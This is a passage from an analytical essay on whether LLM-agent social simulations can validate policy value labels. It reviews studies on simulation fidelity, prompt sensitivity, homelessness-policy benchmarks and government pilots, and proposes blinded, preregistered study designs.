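Later studies support using simulations for pilots. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments with agents based on GPT-4o. The experiments test whether people:

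- take more risks when a choice is about losses;
- see hostile intent behind a harmful military event;
- think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

The original participants had decided alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader. The simulated individuals reproduced the human effects in all three experiments, though sometimes the effects were too large or too small. In groups, the simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons.

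The group result is weaker evidence than it seems, because discussion had not significantly weakened the biases among the human participants. A simulation in which discussion changed nothing could also have got the directions right. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, report a similar pattern for a survey experiment on how people judge accuracy, where the models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size.

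### Twelve experiments and two scores

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *HumanStudy-Bench* by rebuilding 12 classic studies of judgement, strategic games and social behaviour with the original instructions and statistical tests. Each simulation had as many agents as the original had participants. They tested each of ten models in four ways, giving the agents no description, an instruction to act as a human participant, demographic details, or demographic details with a life story.

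Their first score measures whether agents and people support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. For a single test, it is

$$A = \pi_h \pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

$\pi_h$ is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and $\pi_a$ is the same probability given the agents' data. Both start from even odds. In a study of how far people overestimate the number of others who share their choices, the human data make the effect almost certain, so $\pi_h$ is close to 1. If the agents' data give a probability of 0.13, the score is also 0.13, though the paper's worked example gives 0.20. The full version of the score is also near zero for a clear effect in the wrong direction.

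The other score compares the sizes of the effects:

$$ECS = \rho \times \frac{2\, s_h s_a}{(m_h - m_a)^2 + s_h^2 + s_a^2}$$

- $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' effect sizes and the human ones.
- $m_h$ and $m_a$ are the average effect sizes for people and agents, and $s_h$ and $s_a$ are their standard deviations. The fraction equals 1 when the averages and spreads match.

Suppose three effects have sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in people. Agents with effects of 2, 5 and 8 score only 0.05 because each effect is ten times too large, even though the order is right. Agents with effects of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 have the first two effects swapped but score 0.5 because the scale is right.

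The best score for agreeing on whether effects exist was 0.53, and the average for single models was 0.40. The best score for effect sizes was 0.265. Liu and colleagues estimate that repeating the studies with people would score about 0.93, because human results also vary by chance.

The agents were worst at ranking the effects by size. Some combinations of model and description got the overall scale almost exactly right, but none had a correlation above 0.31. This is a serious weakness for value labels, because a simulation that cannot tell large effects from small ones cannot rank policies.

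More detailed descriptions did not reliably improve the results. For nine of the ten models, demographic details improved agreement on whether effects exist, but adding a life story helped some models and hurt others. Drawing each response from a randomly chosen model made the results worse.

Different tasks may explain why these agents reached a correlation of at most 0.31 when GPT-4 reached 0.91. GPT-4 predicted people's average responses in survey experiments, whereas each agent had to behave like one participant, often in a game or a reasoning task. The models recognised most of the classic studies but still failed to reproduce them. So a language model may have learned how an experiment usually turns out and still generate participants who do not behave that way. The ten models were mostly small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. The strongest models of late 2026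 might do better, although larger models had no clear advantage within this group.

### Why accurate individuals are not enough

Even agents that gave the same answers as real people could respond wrongly to a policy, just as a calibrated model can. Suppose that dropping a registration requirement would raise the share of homeless people who see a doctor from 40% to 60%. A simulation that matches the 40% but predicts a rise to only 42% is no help in judging the policy. One that predicts a rise from 70% to 90% gets the 20-point effect right, even though its starting level is wrong.

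Interaction can also turn a tiny error about one person into a huge error about the group. Imagine 100 people who are entitled to a new benefit, each of whom applies only after enough others have done so. One person needs no example, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first applies, which persuades the next, and eventually all 100 apply. Now suppose a simulation gets 99 of these people exactly right, but the person who needed one example needs two in the simulation. The first person applies and nobody follows. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this argument about riots in 1978.)

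A lack of diversity among agents is just as damaging here. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes LLM agents' tendency to act as an "average persona". In the benefit example, the number of others who must apply before a person will do so averages 49.5. If every agent had that average threshold, nobody would apply because nobody would be willing to go first.

### The same person as a bullet list

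Real LLM simulations can be just as fragile as the artificial benefit example. In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should check whether their results hold under reasonable changes to the design and the prompt. They published a fuller set of experiments that October in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*.

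In one simulation, two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. The prompt describes each agent as a strategic player who wants to maximise its points. The researchers wrote this description as a plain paragraph, a bullet list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the description was a paragraph and 23.0% when it was a bullet list.

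They also reworded the game in terms of morality or risk and changed how the prompt presented earlier rounds. The table gives the largest change in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
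| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The results in this table would have been hard to predict, and we can learn little about one model by testing another. In the May experiments, the same format change moved one model by 76 points and another by only 1.

For three of the four models, switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed cooperation more when agents played each other than when they played four opponents with fixed strategies. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by 27 points on average against the fixed opponents. When two GPT-5.2 agents with the same description played each other, it changed by 75 points, presumably because each defection gave the other agent a reason to defect. For DeepSeek, the change was slightly smaller when the agents played each other.

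The other experiment simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions, who could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly agents interacted with others who shared their views, using an index that is 0 if opinions make no difference and 1 if agents interact only with those who agree. Rewriting the descriptions from bullet points to prose changed the index by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 but only 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-5.2, this was nearly three times the effect of changing how often the agents were active, which alters the simulated network itself.

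A policy study compares two runs with the same format, so some of this sensitivity may cancel out, but not always. If the format already makes 98% of agents cooperate, a policy that encourages cooperation can raise the rate by at most two percentage points. With the format that produces 23% cooperation, the same policy could appear to have a large effect.

Ye and colleagues propose matching the strength of the audit to the claim. Researchers who are exploring possibilities should at least show that a result does not depend on a single prompt, model or random seed. Claims about why something happens need more checks, and claims about policies need the most, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a prediction. A simulation could pass such an audit and still be inaccurate. If the same criticism of a hostel appears many times in a language model's training data, its agents may avoid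 the hostel in every format.

### Testing a cause by changing it

A simulation can also produce the right pattern for the wrong reason. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, propose testing a suspected cause by adding it to the simulation and seeing what changes. They add one sentence to every agent's description and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. They write down the expected direction of the effect beforehand and repeat the comparison with different models and wordings. They also fix the settings of the simulated world before testing any sentence, so they cannot tune it to favour one.

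Eight sentences given to language-model agents were tested in a simulated neighbourhood of 32 homes. Without any of them, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households moved out every six months, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. A sentence about not wanting to live among mostly different neighbours widened the gap to 6.0 points, and one about wanting children to grow up among different kinds of people narrowed it to 0.7 points. Neither result is very surprising, since the sentences come close to telling the agents whether to leave.

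The failures are more instructive. According to contact theory, people think better of another group once they get to know its members. The researchers added a sentence telling households that they felt this way, and expected the gap to narrow, but it hardly changed. With the sentence, 34% of the agents' actions involved neighbours, compared with 43% without it. The sentence had not produced any extra contact, so the run did not test what contact does.

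The records can also rule out an explanation when the outcome does change. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads, some sentences changed contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what others did, so imitation could not have caused that change.

Across four simulated worlds, 12 of the 23 sentences had a clear effect in the expected direction, when chance alone would have produced about one. But in a game about contributing to a shared project, expressing a dislike of inequality in different words moved the outcome in opposite directions.

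This method could test whether a simulated harm arises for the reason the experts give. If they say a rent subsidy hurts tenants because landlords raise rents, the modeller can freeze rents in an otherwise identical run. If tenants do just as badly, the harm in the simulation has another cause. Liu and colleagues stress that the method does not replace evidence from people, because it shows only what causes what inside the simulation.

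### What a forecasting record adds

AI systems have a much better record at forecasting real events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between professional forecasters and bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

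On another benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The comparison depends on extrapolation because its human forecasts date from 2024.

Such a record is much better evidence than an expert's opinion that a simulation looks plausible. The forecasters commit to their predictions before the event, so the answer cannot be in a bot's training data and nobody can adjust the forecast until it looks right. The bots could also fail, and they clearly did in several earlier contests. People can use the earlier scores to judge how far to trust the next forecast, as Jane can with the weather in Parker's example. Most simulations have no such record. As of 2025, Anthis and colleagues had not seen a study that preregistered a simulation's predictions.

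The forecasting record is not evidence that simulations are accurate, though. A bot can forecast an election without simulating any voters, so its score does not measure how realistically simulated tenants respond to a fine. Policy questions are also harder to score. A forecast of how many people will lose their homes if a city introduces fines can be scored only if the city introduces them. Even then, a modeller would have to use similar cities to estimate how many people would have lost their homes without the fines.

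A language model's direct forecast is a useful baseline for a simulation. A modeller could describe the policy to a language model and ask what will happen, then run the simulated society and compare both predictions with the outcome. If the simulation is no more accurate than the direct forecast over a series of policies, simulating the people has not improved the prediction.

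## What changes when AI recommends, models and scores a policy?

To check a value label, someone has to propose policies, label them, write the program, supply the simulated people and judge the outcome. Language models can now do all of these jobs, and some researchers use them for several in one study.

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) looked for policies against harms from AI, such as political manipulation. They started with short stories that GPT-4 had written, set about five years ahead, in which the harm occurs. A language model rewrote each story as if a set of policies were in force, and a model set up to match ratings by members of the public scored how severe and widespread the harm was in the new version. The 31 policies against manipulation can be combined in just over two billion ways,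 and a search algorithm explored these combinations. Members of the public proposed the policies and the researchers estimated the costs, but how well a policy works in a story depends on what the language model writes. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their scores track perceived harm, not actual harm, and offer the results as a starting point for deliberation.

AI can also write the proposals or argue for them. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), simulated organisations draft policies, and the researchers check whether people agree about the direction of the impacts. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested agents that deliberate for the people they represent. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. Most of the 746 human participants would have preferred to take part themselves.

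When one model does several jobs, it tends to make related mistakes in each. Suppose the training text exaggerates how many homeless people finish job-training courses. The model proposes a course, labels it as giving people control over their lives, generates homeless people who attend every week, and rates the outcome highly. All four results come from the same exaggeration, so they aren't independent support for the course. Three reviewers who each miss a mistake 30% of the time will all miss it about 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they always miss the same mistakes. Using another company's model for some of the jobs helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

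### Homelessness policy in four cities

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, compared language models with experts on homelessness policy, and then simulated some of the policies. Their benchmark has 170 scenarios: 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, and 10 that are not about any particular city. In each one, a non-profit must choose between four policies. For example, Barcelona has 24 million euros of EU money, which could pay for:

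- 92 small homes made from shipping containers;
- permanent flats in neighbouring towns;
- 600 rent vouchers with job coaching;
- a community land trust with 50 cooperative flats and urban farms.

The researchers wrote one Barcelona scenario by hand with local experts. GPT-4.1 generated the others, including the policies, and tagged each policy with the capabilities from Nussbaum's list of ten that it should restore. These tags serve as value labels, so a language model did most of the labelling, although researchers and experts reviewed the scenarios.

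Six experts took part, two each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, and none from Macau. They were scholars who worked in or with local non-profits. Each received 10 local scenarios and the 10 general ones, and ranked the four policies for each scenario. The researchers told them there was no single correct answer. The table shows how often two parties had the same first choice.

| Scenarios | GPT-4.1 and an expert | Two experts |
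|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |
| General | 40% | 33% |

GPT-4.1 matched the experts' choices at least as often as the experts matched each other's. But each city had only ten scenarios, so few that someone choosing at random would match a given expert on five or more of them about 8% of the time.

The South Bend result is also more informative about the experts than about GPT-4.1. The two experts had the same first choice in only two of the ten scenarios. In the other eight, nobody could match both of them, so the highest possible average agreement was 60%, and GPT-4.1 came close to it. Its choices were within the range of expert opinion, which was wide in South Bend.

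The experts' first choices more often served practical reason (being able to plan one's own life) and affiliation, while GPT-4.1's more often served life, health and physical safety. For people living in their cars in South Bend, an expert chose grants to move them into stable rooms, and GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park. This difference is plausible, but it depends on tags showing which of these each policy serves, and GPT-4.1 supplied most of them. An expert might have tagged the car park as affiliation, because people who park there have neighbours.

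### From a paragraph to a table of needs

Le Coz and colleagues then took three Barcelona scenarios in which the expert and GPT-4.1 had chosen different policies, and ran both choices in a version of the Barcelona poverty model. Georgina Curto worked on both projects. For homeless agents, the model has a table of how well each of 11 actions satisfies each of 14 needs. Going to a reception centre, for instance, has a value of 0.7 for shelter.

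Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each policy into changes to this table. Its prompt told it to:

1. identify the actions that the policy affects most;
2. identify the needs that are "most improved by the policy";
3. find the matching cells in the table;
4. change them by 0.01 to 0.03, or by at most 0.02 if the cell was zero;
5. check that the changes made sense.

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 raises the shelter value of a reception centre from 0.70 to 0.73. According to the prompt, an action adds 0.7 times its table value to the agent's satisfaction, so a visit now adds 0.511 instead of 0.490. The simulation represents the policy only as this small increase. The budget, the rents and the difference between 92 homes and 600 vouchers matter only if DeepSeek-R1 took them into account when choosing the new value.

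The AI is prompted only for what a policy improves, not what it makes worse, and it must change the table, so even a useless policy would get some benefits. The limits on the changes also favour some policies. No action in the original table satisfies the need for family, so a programme that reunites people with their relatives could add at most 0.02 to any cell in that row. By contrast, a better reception centre could add 0.03 to a value that is already high.

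The researchers ran 80 agents for two simulated months, ten times with each policy and ten times without. The table shows the change in homeless agents' average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scenario | Chosen by | Physiological | Safety | Belonging | Esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1 | Expert | −0.004 | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
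| 3 | GPT-4.1 | +0.012 | +0.031 | +0.012 | +0.036 |
| 3 | Expert | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009 | +0.035 |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | +0.014 | +0.031 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| 5 | Expert | +0.002 | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

Le Coz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's choices met the agents' needs slightly better. In scenario 3 the two policies are practically identical. In the other two scenarios the largest difference is in belonging, which decreased under the expert's policy even though the prompt asked only for improvements. Presumably one activity became more rewarding and drew agents away from others that gave them company. Nobody knows whether homeless people in Barcelona would do the same.

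Even without any policy, the homeless agents' safety needs were 96% satisfied and their esteem needs 94%, which is hard to reconcile with sleeping in the street. Ten runs per policy are enough to show that some of these differences aren't due to chance in the simulation, but the researchers appear to have used only one edited table per policy. If DeepSeek-R1 had produced a slightly different table, the order of the two policies might have changed.

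### Which results are independent?

Le Coz and colleagues argue that there is "no circularity" in asking language models to rank policies that a language model helped to write, because ranking is a different task. They are partly right, since writing four options doesn't determine which one GPT-4.1 will put first. But GPT-4.1 may have described one option more attractively than the rest, in a style that also makes the model more likely to choose it. The experts also could not choose a policy that wasn't on the list.

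The experts' choices and GPT-4.1's choices are still the most independent pair in the study, because neither party saw the other's answers. Agreement between language models means much less. Apart from the smallest, the six models in the study had the same first choice as one another about 70–80% of the time. Suppose two models each match an expert half the time, and otherwise pick one of the other three options at random. They would then agree with each other in only a third of scenarios:

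$$0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{3} \approx 0.33$$

Even if only one of the other options were tempting, the models would agree half the time. Some scenarios are easier than others, which would raise the rate of agreement, but the models probably also share preferences that the experts do not have.

This matters for the simulation because DeepSeek-R1 comes from the same company as DeepSeek V3, one of the models that usually made the same choice as the others. If DeepSeek-R1 has similar preferences, it may have given GPT-4.1's policies larger benefits, and the simulation's results would then restate GPT-4.1's opinion in numbers. The prompt sensibly left out who had chosen each policy, but that doesn't remove a shared preference for certain kinds of policy. The study did not test for such a preference, and until someone does, the simulation's results add little to the fact that GPT-4.1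 and the experts disagreed.

### When experts write the answer key

Another way to evaluate AI on policy work is to compare its solutions with those written by experts. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind for agent-based modelling. It has 20 complete policy problems with expert solutions, 65 smaller tasks such as calibrating agents' behaviour, and 200 automatically generated tasks. The best systems reached a "coverage rate" of 24.5% on the complete problems, 15.04% on the smaller tasks and 14.5% on the generated ones. These scores are out of date, since they come from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024.

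The coverage rate measures how much of the AI's wording overlaps with the reference text. "The subsidy will reduce homelessness" and "the subsidy will not reduce homelessness" overlap almost completely, while a correct answer in different words may score badly. The benchmark also measures compliance with ethical standards by overlap with a text that states them.

A better measure of agreement would still treat the experts' answers as correct. If the experts are right about 70% of policies, an AI that always agrees with them scores 100% but is right about only 70%, while an AI that is always right scores only 70%. High agreement shows that a system can reproduce expert work, which is useful if a city wants a cheaper first draft, but it cannot show that the experts' solutions would work.

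*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compares several standards for deciding which homeless households should get housing first. Homelessness services in St. Louis use questionnaires to score how vulnerable each household is, and caseworkers consider the scores when they decide who gets housing. The researchers gave language models the questionnaire answers of 1,584 households, two households at a time, asked which should have priority, and combined the models' choices into rankings.

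When the same model ranked the same households twice, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03 to 0.48. The correlation between the models' rankings and the main official score ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. To compare the rankings with caseworkers' decisions, the researchers calculated the chance that a household that received intensive housing help ranked above one that did not. Guessing would give 50%. Among single adults, the chance was 69% for the official score, about 62% for Llama and about 52% for DeepSeek. Among families and young people, it was between 50% and 57% for the official scores and the models.

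The models' poor results may be out of date. The records were confidential, so the researchers could use only two small models that ran on their own computers. But the official score was also a poor predictor of who got help, partly because a caseworker can offer only the housing that is free that day. Among families and young people, an AI that matched the score perfectly would have predicted who got help little better than chance.

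In another part of the study, the researchers showed eight models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households from public data. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight consistently gave the more intensive help to the household at lower risk. In an earlier version of the experiment, some lay people had favoured lower-risk households and others higher-risk ones. American homelessness services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first, so a council that consulted all eight models would have received a nearly unanimous second opinion that conflicted with its own rules.

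### Turning published papers into simulations

AI can also write the simulation. *The Policy Test Lab* (Buettner and Saremi, 2026) describes a tool that a research centre at the Stevens Institute of Technology is developing for the US Department of War, with support from the Naval Postgraduate School. The user asks a policy question, and AI agents list stakeholders and search terms, then look for papers with suitable models. The user picks a paper, and other agents extract its model and write it in Python. The traditional approach starts with interviewing the people a policy affects and can take two years.

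The tool is at an early stage. To limit costs, it accepts papers of up to 50 pages and builds very simple versions of their models. The developers tested the approach on an existing simulation of how military programmes move through funding and approval.

| Measure | Original model | AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes that succeed | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| Average time to an early milestone | 843 days | 859 days |
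| Cost growth | 1.45 times | 1.39 times |

Buettner and Saremi report an accuracy of 96.6%. This figure appears to come from averaging the three differences, with the first counted as 4.1 percentage points. Relative to 53.0%, that difference is 7.7%, which would make the average accuracy about 95.4%. More importantly, both columns come from models, and the AI's version also used language models to mimic distributions in the original so that its output would match. The test therefore shows that the agents can imitate a simulation, but it doesn't show how real programmes perform.

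A tool like this could save months of programming and make it easier to rebuild published models. But experts' opinions can also enter the simulation through the equations the tool copies from papers. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) warns that unconstrained use of language models can weaken reproducibility and validation.

The tool is based on a method by the systems engineer William Rouse. For policies that nobody has tried, Rouse suggests checking whether the model reproduces performance under current policies, which he calls a weak form of validation. He also suggests using the results to form ideas for later empirical study.

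### What governments use so far

Published accounts of governments using AI mostly describe narrower tasks than simulating a policy's effects. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes Echo, an app that tests draft announcements on AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups. In a trial with a $2 billion scheme to support low wages, a persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost, while a "critical intellectual" asked what would change after the three years of support ended. Clearer wording might be enough to answer the objection, but the question concerns the policy itself. GovTech Singapore calls the reactions "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officials to take better questions to real focus groups, which remain the check on Echo's output.

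British government departments have piloted Policy Atlas, a tool from the innovation charity Nesta that finds and summarises policy evidence. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. The tool can help officials scope policy options, but it does not simulate how citizens would react.

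Officials who wanted to go further would find little guidance on what validation to require. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* reports no known, widely adopted rules for when and how governments may use LLM-agent simulations. It predicts that governments will be slow to adopt such simulations, partly because elected officials would take the blame for a faulty one.

### A graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents

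*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes the best-documented case of practical use, a 16-month collaboration with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The first simulation had 100 agents that spread rumours online during a lockdown. The officials cared about this problem but had little use for the simulation because they could not compare it with what people post in private channels or abroad.

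So the researchers turned to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, an event the officials could watch. Early versions left out wheelchair users, bottlenecks and volunteers, and the officials noticed these gaps only when they saw the simulation. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the researchers discovered that they had also left out relatives and friends, who made up more than half of the people there. The worst congestion formed where students went to find their families. The next version included families and had nearly 13,000 agents. GPT-4.1 generated the agents' decisions and messages, while ordinary rules moved the agents around the stadium.

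The officials found that ordinary departures in this version matched their experience of about 20 minutes, which made them willing to explore emergencies. Their first idea, moving the volunteers, made little difference in the simulation, but opening an unused exit cut the time it took 80% of people to leave by 23%. The university sent the exit for a feasibility review. It also adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

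This is more outside evidence than most LLM simulations have. But Li and colleagues had revised the model after watching the ceremony, so its match with a normal departure was closer to calibration than to a held-out test, which the next year's ceremony could provide. Nobody observed an emergency, when people may behave very differently, and the researchers did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. They also did not compare their model with a traditional one without a language model, which might have shown the same benefit from an extra exit near the worst congestion.

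Li and colleagues think such simulations are most useful when people can observe a recurring normal situation, officials can change something themselves, and the outcome is practical, such as minutes to leave a stadium. Value labels seldom meet the last condition because officials cannot measure discrimination, for example, the way they can time an evacuation. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) recommends treating a policy simulation as a workshop for exploring a problem rather than as a "crystal ball", because the answers people would expect from a crystal ball do not exist.

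### Principles for officials

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer policymakers five general principles:

- Control: people decide what the model is for and remain able to do the work without it.
- Rigour: they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources and human expertise.
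- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to.
- Fairness: they look for groups and views that the model under-represents, and consult other sources about them.
- Transparency: they disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it affected the substance.

Fourie and colleagues followed the last principle themselves by disclosing that a language model had drafted their summary table. The principles cover the use of language models in policymaking generally, but not how several uses in one project depend on one another. An official could check the sources, name a responsible person and disclose everything, yet still let the same model propose a policy, translate it into a simulation and score the result.

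*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* comes closer to ruling this out by proposing that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and that developers should publish reports on who built it, whom they consulted and how they validated it. This would separate the people involved, but they could still use the same model.

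## How can a study be designed so that the simulation could contradict the experts?

Separating the people who build a simulation from those who judge it is easier at the start of a study than at the end. The Barcelona study is small enough that a redesign can be sketched here. Aguilera and colleagues could have kept their program and most of their data and still given the simulation a real chance of contradicting the NGOs.

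### Choose the policies before anyone labels them

The researchers would first choose policies by a rule that ignores experts' opinions of them. They could take every national or Catalan measure from the past ten years that applies to people without a home or an income, or a random sample if there are too many. The list would include clear cases, such as fines for sleeping outside, and disputed ones, such as a ban on evicting tenants who owe rent.

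Several experts would then label each policy without consulting one another. The study should keep the policies they disagree on, because any clear result will contradict at least one expert. If two lawyers think an eviction ban helps the poor and a housing economist thinks it hurts them, a modeller who wants to please the experts has no obvious result to aim for.

Each label also needs a prediction about who will be affected, on what measure, and how soon. A simulation could contradict "more people sleeping outside within a year", but "discriminates against the poor" is too vague. Specifying these details would have prevented the mismatch between the Barcelona housing norm and the Gini coefficient.

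### Keep the labels from the programmers

In Barcelona, the labels and the modellers' understanding of the policies came partly from the same source. In the redesigned study, different people would do these jobs:

- Labellers classify the policies and then have no further part until the results are final.
- Informants answer factual questions, such as what share of fines people paid last year. Nobody asks them whether fines are harmful.
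- Programmers work from the text of the law and the informants' answers, without seeing the labels.
- Judges decide whether the outcomes are harmful. They see results for "policy A" or "policy B", without the policies' names.

*Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (2020) lists this kind of blinding among remedies for researcher bias and notes that few people in that field had tried it.

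Hiding the experts' labels from the programmers works badly when the labels are obvious. A programmer who reads that anyone sleeping in the street must pay 500 euros can guess what a homelessness charity thinks of the policy. The researchers should therefore ask the programmers to guess every label once the code is final. If the programmers do no better than chance on the disputed policies, agreement between the simulation and the experts on those policies deserves more weight than agreement on the obvious ones.

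A more direct check is to give two programmers the same law, but tell one that experts consider it harmful and the other that they consider it helpful. If the simulated outcomes match what each programmer was told, the stated opinion has influenced the code. This is expensive with human programmers, and it requires deceiving at least one of them. When a language model translates policies into code, as in the four-city homelessness study, researchers need to change only one word in the prompt.

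### Write down what would count against a label

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows why simulations with language models need it. She tested whether an arbitrary number would pull a model's estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse effect. They could also have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented this as a robustness check.

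In Vaccaro's template, researchers report the exact model version, the full prompt and the rule for handling refusals. They also report how many prompts they tried beforehand, because they may have kept the one that gave the result they expected.

For the Barcelona housing norm, an entry might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

- **Label:** helps the poor.
- **Measure:** the share of agents without a home at the end of the run.
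- **Supports the label:** a fall of at least two percentage points.
- **Counts against it:** a rise of at least two points.
- **Undecided:** anything in between.
- **Runs:** 100 with the policy and 100 without, using the same starting populations.

Several of the Barcelona norms had effects so small that they could be due to chance. Without the "undecided" category, a study has to count such results for or against the experts.

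The simulation must also be able to give either answer. Liu and colleagues required their simulated neighbourhood to average about seven departures per run before they tested any explanation of why households leave, so that the gap between groups could widen or narrow. When agents could take as many actions as they liked, they mostly chatted and did routine things, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six runs, compared with all six when agents were limited to one action per turn. The researchers also found that the program had ignored some decisions to move, so they fixed the fault, added a permanent check and repeated the affected runs. The four-city homelessness study would probably have failed a similar requirement, because no policy could do much for agents whose need for safety was already almost fully satisfied.

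*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022), a paper on simulations that compare statistical methods, also recommends preregistered protocols, but notes that they take extra work and may lower the chance of publication. Preregistration can't fix a circular model, because the model's assumptions will make the preregistered predictions come true anyway.

### Build a second model on a rival theory

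Agents in the Barcelona model act on their needs, and the prospect of a fine or a higher wage does not enter their decisions. An economist would probably start from incentives instead. Cruces, Hernández and Narazani (2025), in *Escaping the Inactivity Trap?*, use a model of this kind, called EUROLAB, to study Spain's minimum income. Leaving aside how many jobs of each type are available, the probability that a household chooses option $j$ is

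$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

where $V_j$ is the value of the option to the household, given the income and free time it provides. As an invented example, suppose not working has a value of 2 and a part-time job has a value of 1. The household takes the job with a probability of 27%. If a new rule lets people keep more of their benefit when they work, and this raises the value of the job to 1.5, the probability rises to 38%.

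Interviews suggest another theory. For *The Social and Labour Effects of Minimum Income Schemes* (2025), Bilbao-Goyoaga Zabala interviewed 31 recipients of the Spanish benefit at length and found that uncertainty about the welfare system shaped their decisions. Some avoided formal work to protect the support they had. In a model based on this theory, an agent might turn down a job that pays more because it doubts that the payments would restart if the job ended.

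The three theories predict different responses when a government lets people on benefits keep more of their wages. The Barcelona agents would not react, the economist's agents would work more, and the distrustful agents might change little until they had seen the new rule work. The researchers can use such differences to decide what to measure in the city.

Ideally, the people building the second model expect the first one to be wrong. *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* recommends working with a "team of rivals", sceptics who help to develop alternative explanations. The rivals also need different sources of facts from the first team, or they will repeat its mistakes.

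### Calculate what happens if nobody reacts

The fixed-behaviour baseline separates a policy's direct effect from the part that depends on simulated behaviour. The researchers need three results:

1. They run the model without the policy and save everything the agents do. Call the outcome $N$.
2. They replay the same actions while applying the policy's payments, penalties or other direct effects. Call this outcome $F$.
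3. They run the full model with the policy, starting from the same population and random numbers. Call this outcome $S$.

The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$S - N = (F - N) + (S - F)$$

$F - N$ is the direct effect, which needs no theory of how people respond. $S - F$ is what the simulation adds.

Here is an invented example. In a small city with plenty of empty rooms, landlords evict 10 tenants in a year. Another 20 people start the year homeless, and 15 of them find a room. Without any new policy, 15 people are therefore homeless at the end of the year. The city considers three policies:

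| Policy | Experts' label | Homeless if nobody reacts | Homeless in the full model | Direct effect | Effect of reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give ten homeless people a home | Helps | 5 | 6 | −10 | +1 |
| Fine people who sleep outside | Harms | 15 | 19 | 0 | +4 |
| Ban evictions | Helps | 5 | 18 | −10 | +13 |

The full model's result matches the experts' judgement about the homes, but only because ten people received one. The simulated behaviour slightly reduced the benefit because one person gave up their home.

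The agreement about fines is more interesting because a fine doesn't directly take anybody's home. In the full model, four people fail to find a room because they spent their deposit savings on fines.

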